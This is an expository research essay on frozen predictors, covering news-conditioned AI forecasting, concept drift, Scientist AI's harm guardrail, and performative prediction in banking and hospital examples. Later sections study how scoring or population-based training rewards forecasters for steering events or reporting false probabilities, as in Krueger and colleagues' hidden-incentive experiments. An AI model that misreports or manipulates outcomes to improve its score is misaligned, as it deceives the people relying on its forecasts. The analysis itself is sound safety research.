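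Exact Bayesians can also be misled by unrepresentative evidence, and this test looked only at the places where the extra patches were unhelpful. Another of Chlon and Huang's results is harder to explain this way. A network that estimates depth from photographs did worse with all four available photographs, averaging 10.17 bits, than with one that showed the point in question, averaging 8.71. The less useful photographs seem to have interfered with its estimates. What goes into a query therefore affects accuracy, even when all of it is true.

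Forecasts should also stay the same when nothing new arrives. Language models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, which is one reason builders of forecasting systems average several runs. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that 86% of the prize-winning systems in an autumn 2025 tournament combined multiple forecasts. It also cites an experiment in which a supervising model had to settle large disagreements between forecasts in 21% of cases. This fell to 6% when the systems searched repeatedly instead of once, which suggests much of the disagreement came from differences in the evidence they found.

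The same review describes a formula that can improve the forecasts without new evidence by rescaling the systems' probabilities to match how often events had happened at each level of confidence. It lowered their average squared error by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, though it would not have helped a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The operator has to fit the formula to past outcomes, so those outcomes affect the released forecasts even though the network's weights are frozen.

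Park and colleagues designed their test to show whether a model will answer from its input when the input contradicts what it learned in training. Most questions included a wrong answer that a model would probably choose if it hadn't seen the news. For example, one item named a new fastest man over 100 metres, and the wrong answers included Usain Bolt. The larger models scored high, which means they usually accepted the news over what they had learned in training. However, the news items were short, plausible statements, and nothing else in the input contradicted them, so the test is little evidence of how models handle a doubtful report.

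It seems to be much harder to make a model ignore what it has learned. The Metaculus review cites a study that told models to forecast past events as if the outcomes were unknown, and found a 52% gap in squared error. This is a serious problem for any comparison of conditioning and retraining that uses past events, because a recently retrained model's training data may include the outcomes, and telling the model to ignore them will not make the test fair.

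New evidence does not fully make up for outdated weights either. The review describes Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions about past news, on which models became less accurate as their training data aged. Over four years, performance fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models relevant articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. The search may have missed important articles, or the models may have relied too much on outdated knowledge when reading the articles it found. These figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

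### Forecasting real events

Testing models on questions about the future ensures that the answers weren't in their training data. Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, competes with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won the latest tournament by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The table shows the bot team's score in each season, where zero means that the teams did equally well.

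| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

Individually, the best people were still ahead. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

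The spring tournament shows most clearly how the bots kept up with events. Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, all with the same instructions. The prompt contained the question, a news summary many paragraphs long, the current date and a statement that the conditions for resolving the question had not yet been met. The last two items are important because, according to the Metaculus review, bots sometimes mistake an open question for a settled one. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, used query-time conditioning with a scaffold that ran several news and web search services in parallel and sent the results to commercial language models.

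There is little sign that competitors retrained their models to follow the news. The descriptions of the leading spring bots do not mention retraining. *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a Metaculus survey covering 48 of the bots, compared 33 features with performance, and none of them concerned retraining. The most likely exception is Mantic, a forecasting company that placed fourth in the spring and has fine-tuned models on past outcomes. According to the Metaculus review, however, Mantic's good results in live tournaments may not have come from a fine-tuned model.

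In a live test that the review cites, removing search from a system called AIA Forecaster multiplied its average squared error by 3.6. Search can find other people's forecasts as well as news, so part of this benefit may come from those forecasts rather than the system's own reading of events. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent direct copying.

The bots' progress between seasons is harder to interpret because their builders switched to models with both more recent training data and better reasoning, and also improved their scaffolds. One comparison suggests that the age of the weights mattered less than one might expect. Among Metaculus's own spring bots, OpenAI's o3 scored 8.46 and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.62 with the same prompt and news service, although o3 had already competed a year earlier. But the margins of error are several points wide, and GPT-5.1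 scored higher than both at 11.32, so other differences between the models could easily hide the effect of newer training data.

Metaculus also does not normally require bots in these tournaments to update their forecasts after submitting them, though its Market Pulse tournaments do. A good result therefore shows that a frozen model can make a good forecast from the day's news, but not whether it would revise that forecast sensibly over the following month.

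The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a different benchmark to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where the price is already a good forecast. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could outperform most entrants by repeating the price, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence that it can work out the implications of news for itself. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that a system anchored to market prices will change its forecasts whenever prices move, even if nothing has happened to justify the change. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the comparison, but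 the objection is reasonable.

Retraining on outcomes can improve forecasting when combined with conditioning. The Metaculus review describes Foresight-32B, a model fine-tuned on resolved questions, which had an average squared error of 0.179 on unseen Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model that received only a prompt. *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026) describes a system that Thinking Machines built with Mantic. They generated 45,000 questions from the news and trained a model to research and answer them, using search tools that returned only information available before each forecast date. On 200 new numerical questions, the trained model was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 on its medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast.

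All 200 questions had forecast dates after the base model's knowledge cutoff, and the system still looked up recent information for each one. Retraining improved the model's ability to find and use evidence, while conditioning supplied the evidence. The experiment did not include a version that received the same recent information only through its weights, so it does not show which method is better for keeping facts up to date.

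A simulation by Thinking Machines illustrates why learning from a small number of outcomes is difficult. It scored two forecasts on each of 250 simulated outcomes, one that matched the true probabilities and one that was overconfident. The overconfident forecast scored higher 60% of the time but much worse on average, because its occasional failures scored so badly. A developer who retrained after every few outcomes could easily reward overconfidence. To reduce this noise, Thinking Machines and Mantic based part of the reward on agreement with a reference forecast from several leading models, which had researched the same question without access to the outcome.

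## Which changes in the world does a frozen predictor miss?

Most of the tests above gave a model new facts about a world that worked in a familiar way. Over several years, the way the world works can also change. In statistics, *concept drift* is a change over time in the relation between a predictor's inputs and the outcomes it predicts. A frozen predictor's ability to follow such a change depends largely on whether its training included similar changes.

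### New facts, new parameters and new mechanisms

The easiest change for a frozen predictor to follow is a new fact produced by a familiar mechanism. For example, when a bank publishes this week's withdrawals, the scaffold adds the figure to the query and the forecast changes.

A mechanism can also stay the same while one of its parameters changes. Suppose the bank has 200 weeks of records, ten of them heavy. Depositors then become more nervous, and three of the next ten weeks are heavy. The Beta forecaster assumes every week has the same chance of being heavy, so it pools all 210 weeks and predicts 15/250, or 6%.

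Another forecaster learned in training that depositors have two moods. When they are calm, 5% of weeks are heavy, and when they are nervous, 30% are. Before the ten weeks, it assigns a 10% probability to depositors having just become nervous. Three heavy weeks in ten are about 25 times as likely if depositors are nervous, so this probability rises to 74%, and the forecast chance of a heavy week rises to 23%. Both forecasters are frozen and receive the full record, but only the two-mood forecaster trained on worlds where the chance of a heavy week can change.

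Now the bank introduces a digital deposit that customers can withdraw in seconds, a mechanism absent from training, and 60% of weeks become heavy. The two-mood forecaster soon assigns almost all its probability to the nervous mood and predicts 30% from then on. Conditioning has captured part of the change, since 30% is closer to the true rate than 5%, but more records will never raise the forecast above 30%.

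Whether a change is a new mechanism or a new fact depends on the predictor. A language model trained on text about both mobile payments and bank runs might predict many of the digital deposit's effects from a description of it in the query.

### Where the errors come from

The 30% ceiling arises because the forecaster's prior excludes the truth. *Survival In-Context* (2026) calls the prior the central modelling assumption of a prior-data fitted network, because it defines the mechanisms the network can learn to infer. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when none of its possible settings matches the real process. Exact Bayesian methods still behave predictably then. With enough data, MCMC converges to the setting closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) explains. For the two-mood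 forecaster, that setting is "nervous".

An amortised network can fail less predictably when the evidence is unlike anything in its training, because training does little to determine its output there. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortised inference, warns that the network's answer may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. After a year of mostly heavy weeks, an exact two-mood Bayesian would predict 30%, but a network trained to imitate it might predict almost anything.

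Evidence can also be too long for the input. TabPFN-3 accepts at most a million rows, which is ample for weekly figures but covers less than twelve days of a log with one row per second. The scaffold would have to drop or summarise most of the log, and weekly totals would hide the change in the speed of the withdrawals.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's error in use into three parts. Context error comes from limited evidence, and even exact Bayesian inference has it. Prior error comes from differences between the simulated tasks and the real ones. Amortisation error is the gap between the network's answer and the exact Bayesian answer under the network's prior. Better training on the same simulations can reduce only amortisation error.

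In a comparison with a very thorough MCMC run, a network's amortisation error was small and appeared mainly at dataset sizes that were rare in training. Amortisation error is undefined for tasks that the prior cannot generate, or for dataset sizes outside the training range, because the prior gives no correct answer to compare with. The network may still do well on such tasks if it generalises beyond its prior, but its training does not guarantee this.

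### How badly amortised inference can fail

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) measured this failure in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, using a psychological model of quick decisions. The model uses reaction times to infer hidden traits, such as how much evidence a person needs before choosing. The researchers trained a network on simulated reaction times, then tested it on datasets in which 10% of the observations were contaminated with very fast guesses, very slow responses or both.

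For each dataset, the distance between the network's posterior and the one MCMC computed was measured. Both used the same incorrect model, which did not account for contamination, so the distance reflects only the network's error in approximating the Bayesian posterior under that model.

| Test data | Median distance from the MCMC posterior |
|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 |
| 10% slow responses | 0.55 |
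| 10% fast and slow responses | 1.90 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 |

The same amount of contamination caused far larger errors in one form than in another, so the share of unusual records is a poor guide to how wrong the answer will be. In another experiment, closer to the case of a missing mechanism, Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to estimate handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4. Its typical error was 0.11 on those digits and between 0.75 and 0.99 on the digits 5 to 9. They also warn that a wrong posterior can look normal, so an operator cannot rely on the network's stated uncertainty to detect the problem.

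### Putting drift into the simulator

Developers who expect the world's parameters to change can simulate worlds in which those parameters change. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) modified TabPFN's simulator so that some causal links in each simulated world strengthen or weaken over time. A second random causal model determines how the links change, and each row has a date. The trained network can estimate the drift in a real table and extrapolate it into the future without changing its weights.

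Helli and colleagues compared this network with the original TabPFN and several other methods on later periods that the evidence did not cover. The network was 75.4% accurate on eight artificial datasets, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. On ten real datasets the gap was smaller, at 73.6% to 71.2%, which they attribute partly to milder drift in the real data and partly to that data's complexity. Preparing for drift also made the network slightly less accurate than the original TabPFN on real data from the same period as the evidence, where there was no drift.

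The drift-resilient network does not help with every kind of change. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 14 other datasets and reports an average change of −1.4 percentage points on shifted data. Every shift that had harmed the original network also harmed this one. Some of these datasets involve changes in the style or background of images, which a simulator of gradual drift is unlikely to cover. Developers have to guess what form future changes will take, and a new financial product may bring a change they did not anticipate.

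A simpler response to drift is to leave old records out of the query. Given only the last ten weeks, the Beta forecaster predicts 10% instead of 6%. Helli and colleagues tested a similar idea with CatBoost, a decision-tree program, and scored it by how often it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. On the artificial datasets, it scored 0.68 when trained on only the latest period, 0.61 on all periods without dates, and 0.73 on all periods with dates. On the real datasets, training on only the latest period did worst, scoring 0.75, compared with 0.79 for all periods without dates and 0.80 with dates. Old records are often still useful, particularly when the predictor is given their dates.

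### Detecting and correcting a mismatch

Schmitt and colleagues' network first compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers, and they trained it so that these numbers follow a standard bell curve for simulated data. If the numbers for real data fall far from that curve, the simulator probably leaves out something that affects the real data. The operator can run this check without knowing any true answers.

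One test of the alarm used a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, with data generated by versions of the model that each lacked one part. With a single time series and a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm detected the problem 99.8% of the time when the missing part was public-health interventions, 78.9% when it was the reporting process, and 63.1% when it was a stage of infection. With five series, it detected the problem almost every time. A bank with only one history is closer to the single-series case, so it may need to pool its records with those of similar banks.

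The alarm can also miss changes that don't show up in the numbers the network compresses the data into. In a simple test, a network that kept two numbers did not detect a change in the spread of the data, while one that kept four did. But the four-number network gave worse answers when the change occurred, so the developers had to choose between a network that detected the change and one that was robust to it.

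Nguyen and colleagues designed an alarm, CALD, for networks like TabPFN. It takes a batch of new cases with unknown outcomes and a few old cases with known outcomes. It then briefly trains the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on the new cases while staying correct on the old ones. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these aims conflict and the error on the old cases stays high. An unusually low error suggests that the new cases are different. Each test starts from the original weights, so the alarm need not alter the predictor in use.

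On the 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and was much less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. If the operator fixes CALD's settings in advance and calibrates it on 99 ordinary batches, an alarm set at the 5% level will go off on at most 6% of ordinary batches. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that CALD can detect a shift covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten benchmarks they checked met the proof's condition, so the evidence that it detects moderate shifts is experimental.

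Another option is to train several copies of the network separately and see where their forecasts differ. Hülskamp and colleagues show that this needs no outcomes either, but it cannot reveal an error that all the copies share. If no copy was trained on fast deposits, all of them may give the same wrong forecast with high confidence.

None of these alarms can detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same. If depositors' ages, balances and Monday withdrawals stay as they were, but the same Monday figure now leads to a heavy week twice as often, the change can be detected only from the outcomes.

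Researchers have also tried to correct the answers. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes three approaches:

- Robust summaries discard the features of the data that the simulator gets wrong. Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, do this by penalising summaries that increase the mismatch between real and simulated data.
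- Generalised Bayesian methods change the updating rule so that unusual observations have less effect.
- Error models explicitly represent the gap between simulation and reality.

Many of these methods need new training or a slow computation for each real dataset, which gives up the main advantage of a frozen network. For example, *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly and Frazier, 2026) concentrates training on simulations that resemble the observed data. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) aims to keep robustness and amortisation. *MA-SBI* (2026) leaves the main network unchanged and uses side information, such as a text description, to correct the observation before the network receives it.

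A correction also requires information about what has changed. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) points out that knowing the size of the gap between real and simulated data is not enough to determine whether a meaningful correction is possible. The bank may learn from an alarm that its forecaster no longer fits, but not that digital deposits are the reason.

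### The assumptions behind Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues use an extremely broad prior to avoid excluding the truth. Requirement 3.11 of their 2026 paper is that the class of causal models includes at least one correct model. They argue that this is plausible because the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. Every model also has a prior probability above zero, so enough evidence could in principle make the correct one the most probable, and the predictor would have no permanent 30% ceiling.

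The predictor could still be slow to move away from 30%, because the prior falls exponentially with the length of a model's description. If the digital-deposit mechanism takes 20 more bits to describe than nervous depositors do, it starts out about a million times less probable. When 60% of weeks are heavy, each week favours it by 0.28 bits on average, so the two explanations become equally probable after about 72 weeks of counts. A product description in the query could greatly shorten that time. The requirement also concerns the ideal posterior, which the trained network may not match on a mechanism it has never worked with.

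Under Requirement 3.32, every future event must have the same causal mechanism as some past event. Bengio and colleagues justify this on the grounds that causal laws, such as the laws of physics, do not change. New data may change the predictor's beliefs about which mechanism is correct, but not the mechanisms themselves.

Whether the bank's withdrawals follow a constant rule depends on which inputs the rule includes. A rule that predicts withdrawals from depositors' mood alone will fail when digital deposits arrive. A rule that also includes the speed of withdrawal can cover both old and new deposits, so it can stay constant. But every past case involved slow withdrawals, so the old data barely constrain the rule at high speed. An ideal Bayesian would spread its probability over many possible rules, and its forecast would stay vague until better evidence arrived. Old data may therefore not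 be enough for an accurate forecast, even when the rule is constant.

The accuracy argument also needs the network to approach the ideal posterior on the questions people actually ask. Assumption 4.13 states this as

λₙ( |Qₜ(y | x) − Pₙ(y | x)| > δₜ ) → 0,

where Qₜ is the network after t steps of training, Pₙ is the ideal posterior given the fixed dataset, and δₜ is an error margin that shrinks to zero. λₙ is the distribution of queries that arise in use, so the formula means that large errors become rare among those queries. From this, Bengio and colleagues prove that unjustified confidence also becomes rare. An example would be a network that gives a heavy week less than 5% when the posterior gives it more than 10%.

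Queries about digital deposits do count in λₙ if people ask them. The assumption is therefore demanding, because training must have prepared the network for evidence that did not yet exist. The assumption also allows errors to concentrate in one topic. If 100 queries in a million concern digital deposits, the network could be badly wrong on all of them and still be accurate on 99.99% of queries. During a run on digital deposits, half of all queries might suddenly concern them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still answer rare queries overconfidently after any finite amount of training, and they compare such answers to established theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions.

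The guardrail in their design is triggered by predicted harm, not by unfamiliar evidence. It compares the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the answer's release, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. Suppose the harm is a bank run, the threshold is 0.3, and releasing a forecast would raise the chance of a run from 2% to 3%. The increase is 0.42, so the guardrail should withhold the forecast. If the Predictor underestimates how fast digital deposits can leave and estimates a rise to only 2.2%, the computed increase is 0.10 and the guardrail releases the forecast. The same network produces both the harm estimate and the forecast, so unfamiliar evidence can make both wrong.

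Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large and leaving a margin for approximation error. This would work well if the network reliably became less certain on unfamiliar evidence, but the results of Schmitt and colleagues give reason to doubt this. It would be sensible to add a separate novelty alarm to the scaffold. Even then, as Bengio and colleagues note, abstention is safe only where giving no answer is safe, and a regulator in the middle of a bank run may need some forecast. Abstention also does not update the predictor.

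### When an operator has to retrain

New facts alone do not require retraining if they fit in the query. Changed parameters require it if training never included such changes and the scaffold cannot compensate by selecting or dating the records. A new mechanism usually requires it, unless the predictor can work out the consequences from a description. Developers of a network like TabPFN can add fast deposits to the simulator and retrain the network on new imaginary worlds, without scoring it on events that its own forecasts affected.

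The operator can find out which case applies by continuing to record outcomes and checking whether the errors shrink as evidence accumulates. After nervousness changes, the two-mood forecaster does badly for a few weeks and then recovers. After digital deposits arrive, its probability of a heavy week reaches 30% but remains too low. If 30% were right, there would be less than a 5% chance of six or more heavy weeks in the next ten, and thirty in fifty would be more than four standard deviations above the expected fifteen. Errors that persist in the same direction, even with the full record in the query, are strong evidence that the predictor lacks the right explanation. An alarm on the inputs can warn the operator before many outcomes are known.

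In many fields, the need to retrain persists. Helli and colleagues cite models of hospital mortality and heart disease that became less accurate over time, and intensive-care models that failed on COVID-19 patients. They also cite fraud detection, which is more troubling because fraudsters change their methods in response to the model. The predictor then helps cause the drift that leads its operator to retrain it, and the new training data record behaviour that its predictions prompted.

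## What goes wrong when a predictor is retrained on events it has influenced?

Suppose depositors read the bank's weekly forecast and react to it. When the forecaster publishes a probability p, the true chance of heavy withdrawals that week becomes

q = 0.05 + 0.6p.

If the forecast is zero, 5% of weeks have heavy withdrawals. A forecast of 50% frightens enough depositors to raise that rate to 35%. If the rate rises linearly with the forecast, the only forecast that matches the rate after its own publication is 12.5%, the solution to p = 0.05 + 0.6p.

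A forecaster scored on live weeks can do better than that. Its expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.05 + 0.5p − 0.2p².

For forecasts between 0 and 1, the expected squared error is lowest at p = 0, where it is 0.050, compared with 0.109 at p = 12.5%. The forecaster therefore scores best by reporting that heavy withdrawals are impossible. That report is false, because withdrawals are still heavy in 5% of weeks, but it keeps depositors calm.

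The error also equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which shows why the false report has the lower error. The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. Reporting zero adds a penalty of only 0.0025 but cuts the first term from 0.109 to 0.0475, because an event that rarely happens is easy to forecast.

This particular falsehood may even help the bank, at least until depositors find out. With a different reaction, though, the best score can go to a forecaster that causes runs, like version B in the supervisor's trial. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, have their own bank-run example, in which a newspaper's AI publishes a probability p and the true probability of a run becomes

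p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent here, but a forecast of 100% has the lowest squared error. A run happens 94.6% of the time after that forecast, so its error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10%.

### Refitting to a finished record

In the first bank example, suppose the operator never scores a forecast on its live effects, but refits the forecaster once a year to the previous year's record. The first forecast is 5%. Ignoring chance variation, 8% of that year's weeks are heavy, so the next forecast is 8%. This alarms depositors a little more, and 9.8% of the following year's weeks are heavy. The next forecasts are 9.8%, 10.9% and 11.5%, with each refit closing 40% of the remaining gap to 12.5%. After nine refits, the forecast is within 0.1 percentage points of 12.5%.

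Refitting and live scoring use the same loss, but they treat the outcomes differently. In a finished record, the share of heavy weeks is a fixed number q. Changing p changes the error at a rate of 2(p − q), so the best choice is p = q. In live scoring, q moves with p, and the rate becomes

2(p − q) + 0.6(1 − 2p).

At 12.5% the first term is zero and the second is 0.45, so a slightly lower forecast would score better. The second term, the reward for steering, is absent when the training program fits a record that the new forecast cannot change.

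### Performative stability and performative optimality

Perdomo and colleagues give general definitions of these two end points. As before, D(A) stands for the data that the world produces while A is in use. Model B is *performatively stable* if no model C would do better on the data that B produces:

Risk(B, D(B)) ≤ Risk(C, D(B)).

Model B is *performatively optimal* if no model C would do better on the data that C itself produces:

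Risk(B, D(B)) ≤ Risk(C, D(C)).

In the bank example, 12.5% is stable and 0% is optimal. An operator who refits a stable model gets the same model back.

The optimal forecast can also be too high. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, the probability of an event is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, which is correct. The optimal forecast is 83%, but the event then happens only 77% of the time.

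Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a stable model or the one with the lowest live loss, partly because they want different things from a model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that a stable model can have a much larger loss than necessary, and they develop methods for minimising the live loss directly. That makes sense if the loss measures what the operator cares about. If readers need a true probability, the stable forecast is the better target, and Oesterheld and colleagues use it as their standard of honesty. Perdomo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between the two models, but it can be loose. For the bank, the limit is 60 percentage points and the actual gap is 12.5.

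Repeated refitting does not always reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is the loss's minimum curvature as the model changes, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. For the bank's squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.6, so the condition holds. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, or 0.6, which matches the sequence above.

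When the condition fails, refitting may never settle. Suppose a regulator lends to the bank whenever the forecast is at least 50%, and withdrawals are heavy every week without the loan and never with it. A forecast of 0% is followed by a year of heavy weeks, so the operator refits to 100%. The regulator then lends, no week is heavy, and the next forecast is 0% again. The forecasts keep alternating and are wrong every year. In milder cases, old data can help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from several earlier rounds reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems, and in their experiments it also got there faster.

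Even when refitting converges, the final forecast may lead to bad outcomes. In the newspaper example, refitting converges to 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. Both final forecasts match the frequency of runs that follows their publication. But at 90%, the bank suffers frequent runs because an early forecast happened to be high and every later record confirmed it. The predictor influenced events through the evidence it was refitted on, though it was never rewarded for steering them.

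### Which training methods find the steering reward?

The usual defence of scoring forecasts is that a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports what she believes. The proof assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most later work has kept it.

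Without the assumption, honesty is rarely the best policy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if nature draws a smooth reaction at random, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never one that matches the resulting probabilities, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. The best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities on average, and in a quarter of the worlds it was at least 0.138 away. (This is the straight-line distance between the two lists of five probabilities.)

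Better scoring rules help only to a limited extent. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. But these rules make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others, so a network trained on them might learn little about the probabilities that are weighted less. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the remaining gap arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also shows that ordinary proper rules can reward manipulation, but it constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions that avoids this in a model that includes audits.

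These results concern the forecast with the best score, which a training program may never find. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested which training programs find it. The tasks were so simple that a learner would almost certainly exploit any reward for steering that its training exposed.

In one task, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so it should predict zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step, so a learner can accept a larger error now to make the problem easier later. In the other task, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises the present reward by half a point and lowers the next one by a full point. The agent's objective is to maximise only the present reward, so it should always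 defect.

Ordinary training passed both tests. Gradient descent learned to predict close to zero, and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that makes well-rewarded actions more likely, learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. It regularly overwrites the weights of the worst-scoring fifth with those of the best-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed by making the false prediction or cooperating with their future selves. Failures were also more common when copying was more frequent.

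Both set-ups used the same loss. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 faced an easier problem afterwards, scored well at the next comparison, and passed on its weights. This is a choice among model versions, like the supervisor's choice between forecasters A and B, except that a program makes it.

Krueger and colleagues expected the longer time horizon of the outer selection step to explain the failures, but population-based training failed even when it compared learners after every step. They suggest that it also exploits a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated just before and so is probably receiving the benefit now. To test this, they tried Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, without a population. In three of five runs the agent still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. A learner set up to ignore future reward may therefore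 still act as if it were pursuing it.

The remedy was to rotate the learners through separate copies of the task, so that when one learner accepted a loss to make the problem easier, a different learner got the benefit. This reduced the failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although ten learners compared at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Rotation did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender whose suggestions change both what users like and who keeps using the service. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also shifted users' interests and the mix of users faster. Compared with ordinary training, it increased these shifts among learners that were more than 60% accurate and reduced them among less accurate ones. This is some reason to expect the problem to grow as learners become more capable, though the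 evidence comes from one toy environment that the researchers built so that recommendations would change users.

Unlike in these tasks, the bank's forecast affects the outcome of the same week, so the present reward already includes the effect of steering. Gradient descent on the squared error would still move the forecast towards 12.5%, because it treats each recorded outcome as fixed when computing the adjustment. A forecaster trained with REINFORCE would instead publish various forecasts and be reinforced for the ones that scored well, which would push its forecasts towards zero. Reinforcement learning on live scores can therefore reward steering when people read the forecasts, even if the learner is completely short-sighted.

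### Hospitals that retrain on treated patients

Hospitals use predictive models to change patients' outcomes. When a model warns that a patient is in danger and treatment succeeds, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation of this effect with a published model. The researchers assumed that the model's warnings led doctors to treat some extra patients, and they changed some of those patients' bad outcomes to good ones. The more often doctors intervened and the better the treatment worked, the less accurate the model appeared, although it had not changed. A hospital that didn't account for this effect might retrain or abandon a useful model.

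Retraining can then cause harm. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain warning sign die without extra treatment and 20% die with it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The original model predicts 40%, so these patients get the treatment and 20% die. A model retrained on the new records predicts 20%, so doctors stop the extra treatment and deaths rise back to 40%. As with the bank and its regulator, the predictions alternate, here between 40% and 20%, and are wrong each time.

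In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of feedback using the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the interventions worked. They always set the mortality model to flag 90% of the patients who died, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag. After one retraining, specificity fell by between 9% and 39%.

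Using one model also made another perform worse. When the hospital built its mortality model after introducing a model for kidney injury, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of specificity, because treating kidney injury had changed who died. When both models were used at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*.

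These figures come from simulated interventions, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how well doctors will follow a model or how effective their response will be. But developers also face the problem in practice. In Scotland, family doctors can see a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission and may act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes this as a difficulty in replacing the score with a new version.

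Feedback can also make a gloomy forecast come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance, so she and similar patients do not receive it, and they die. Retraining on their records lowers the prediction to 0%. The forecast is now accurate for patients treated under the hospital's policy, but it doesn't show that some of them might have survived on ECMO.

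Checking accuracy after release may not reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) considers patients with advanced cancer whose tumours grow either fast or slowly. The hospital used to give every patient radiotherapy. A new model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital now gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

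Suppose the two groups in this example are equally large and that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months on radiotherapy. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it. The new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months per 100 of these patients. Yet the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks survivors above non-survivors, rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. If the hospital tried several models and kept the one with the highest AUC after deployment, it could choose a model whose AUC was high because its use had caused deaths.

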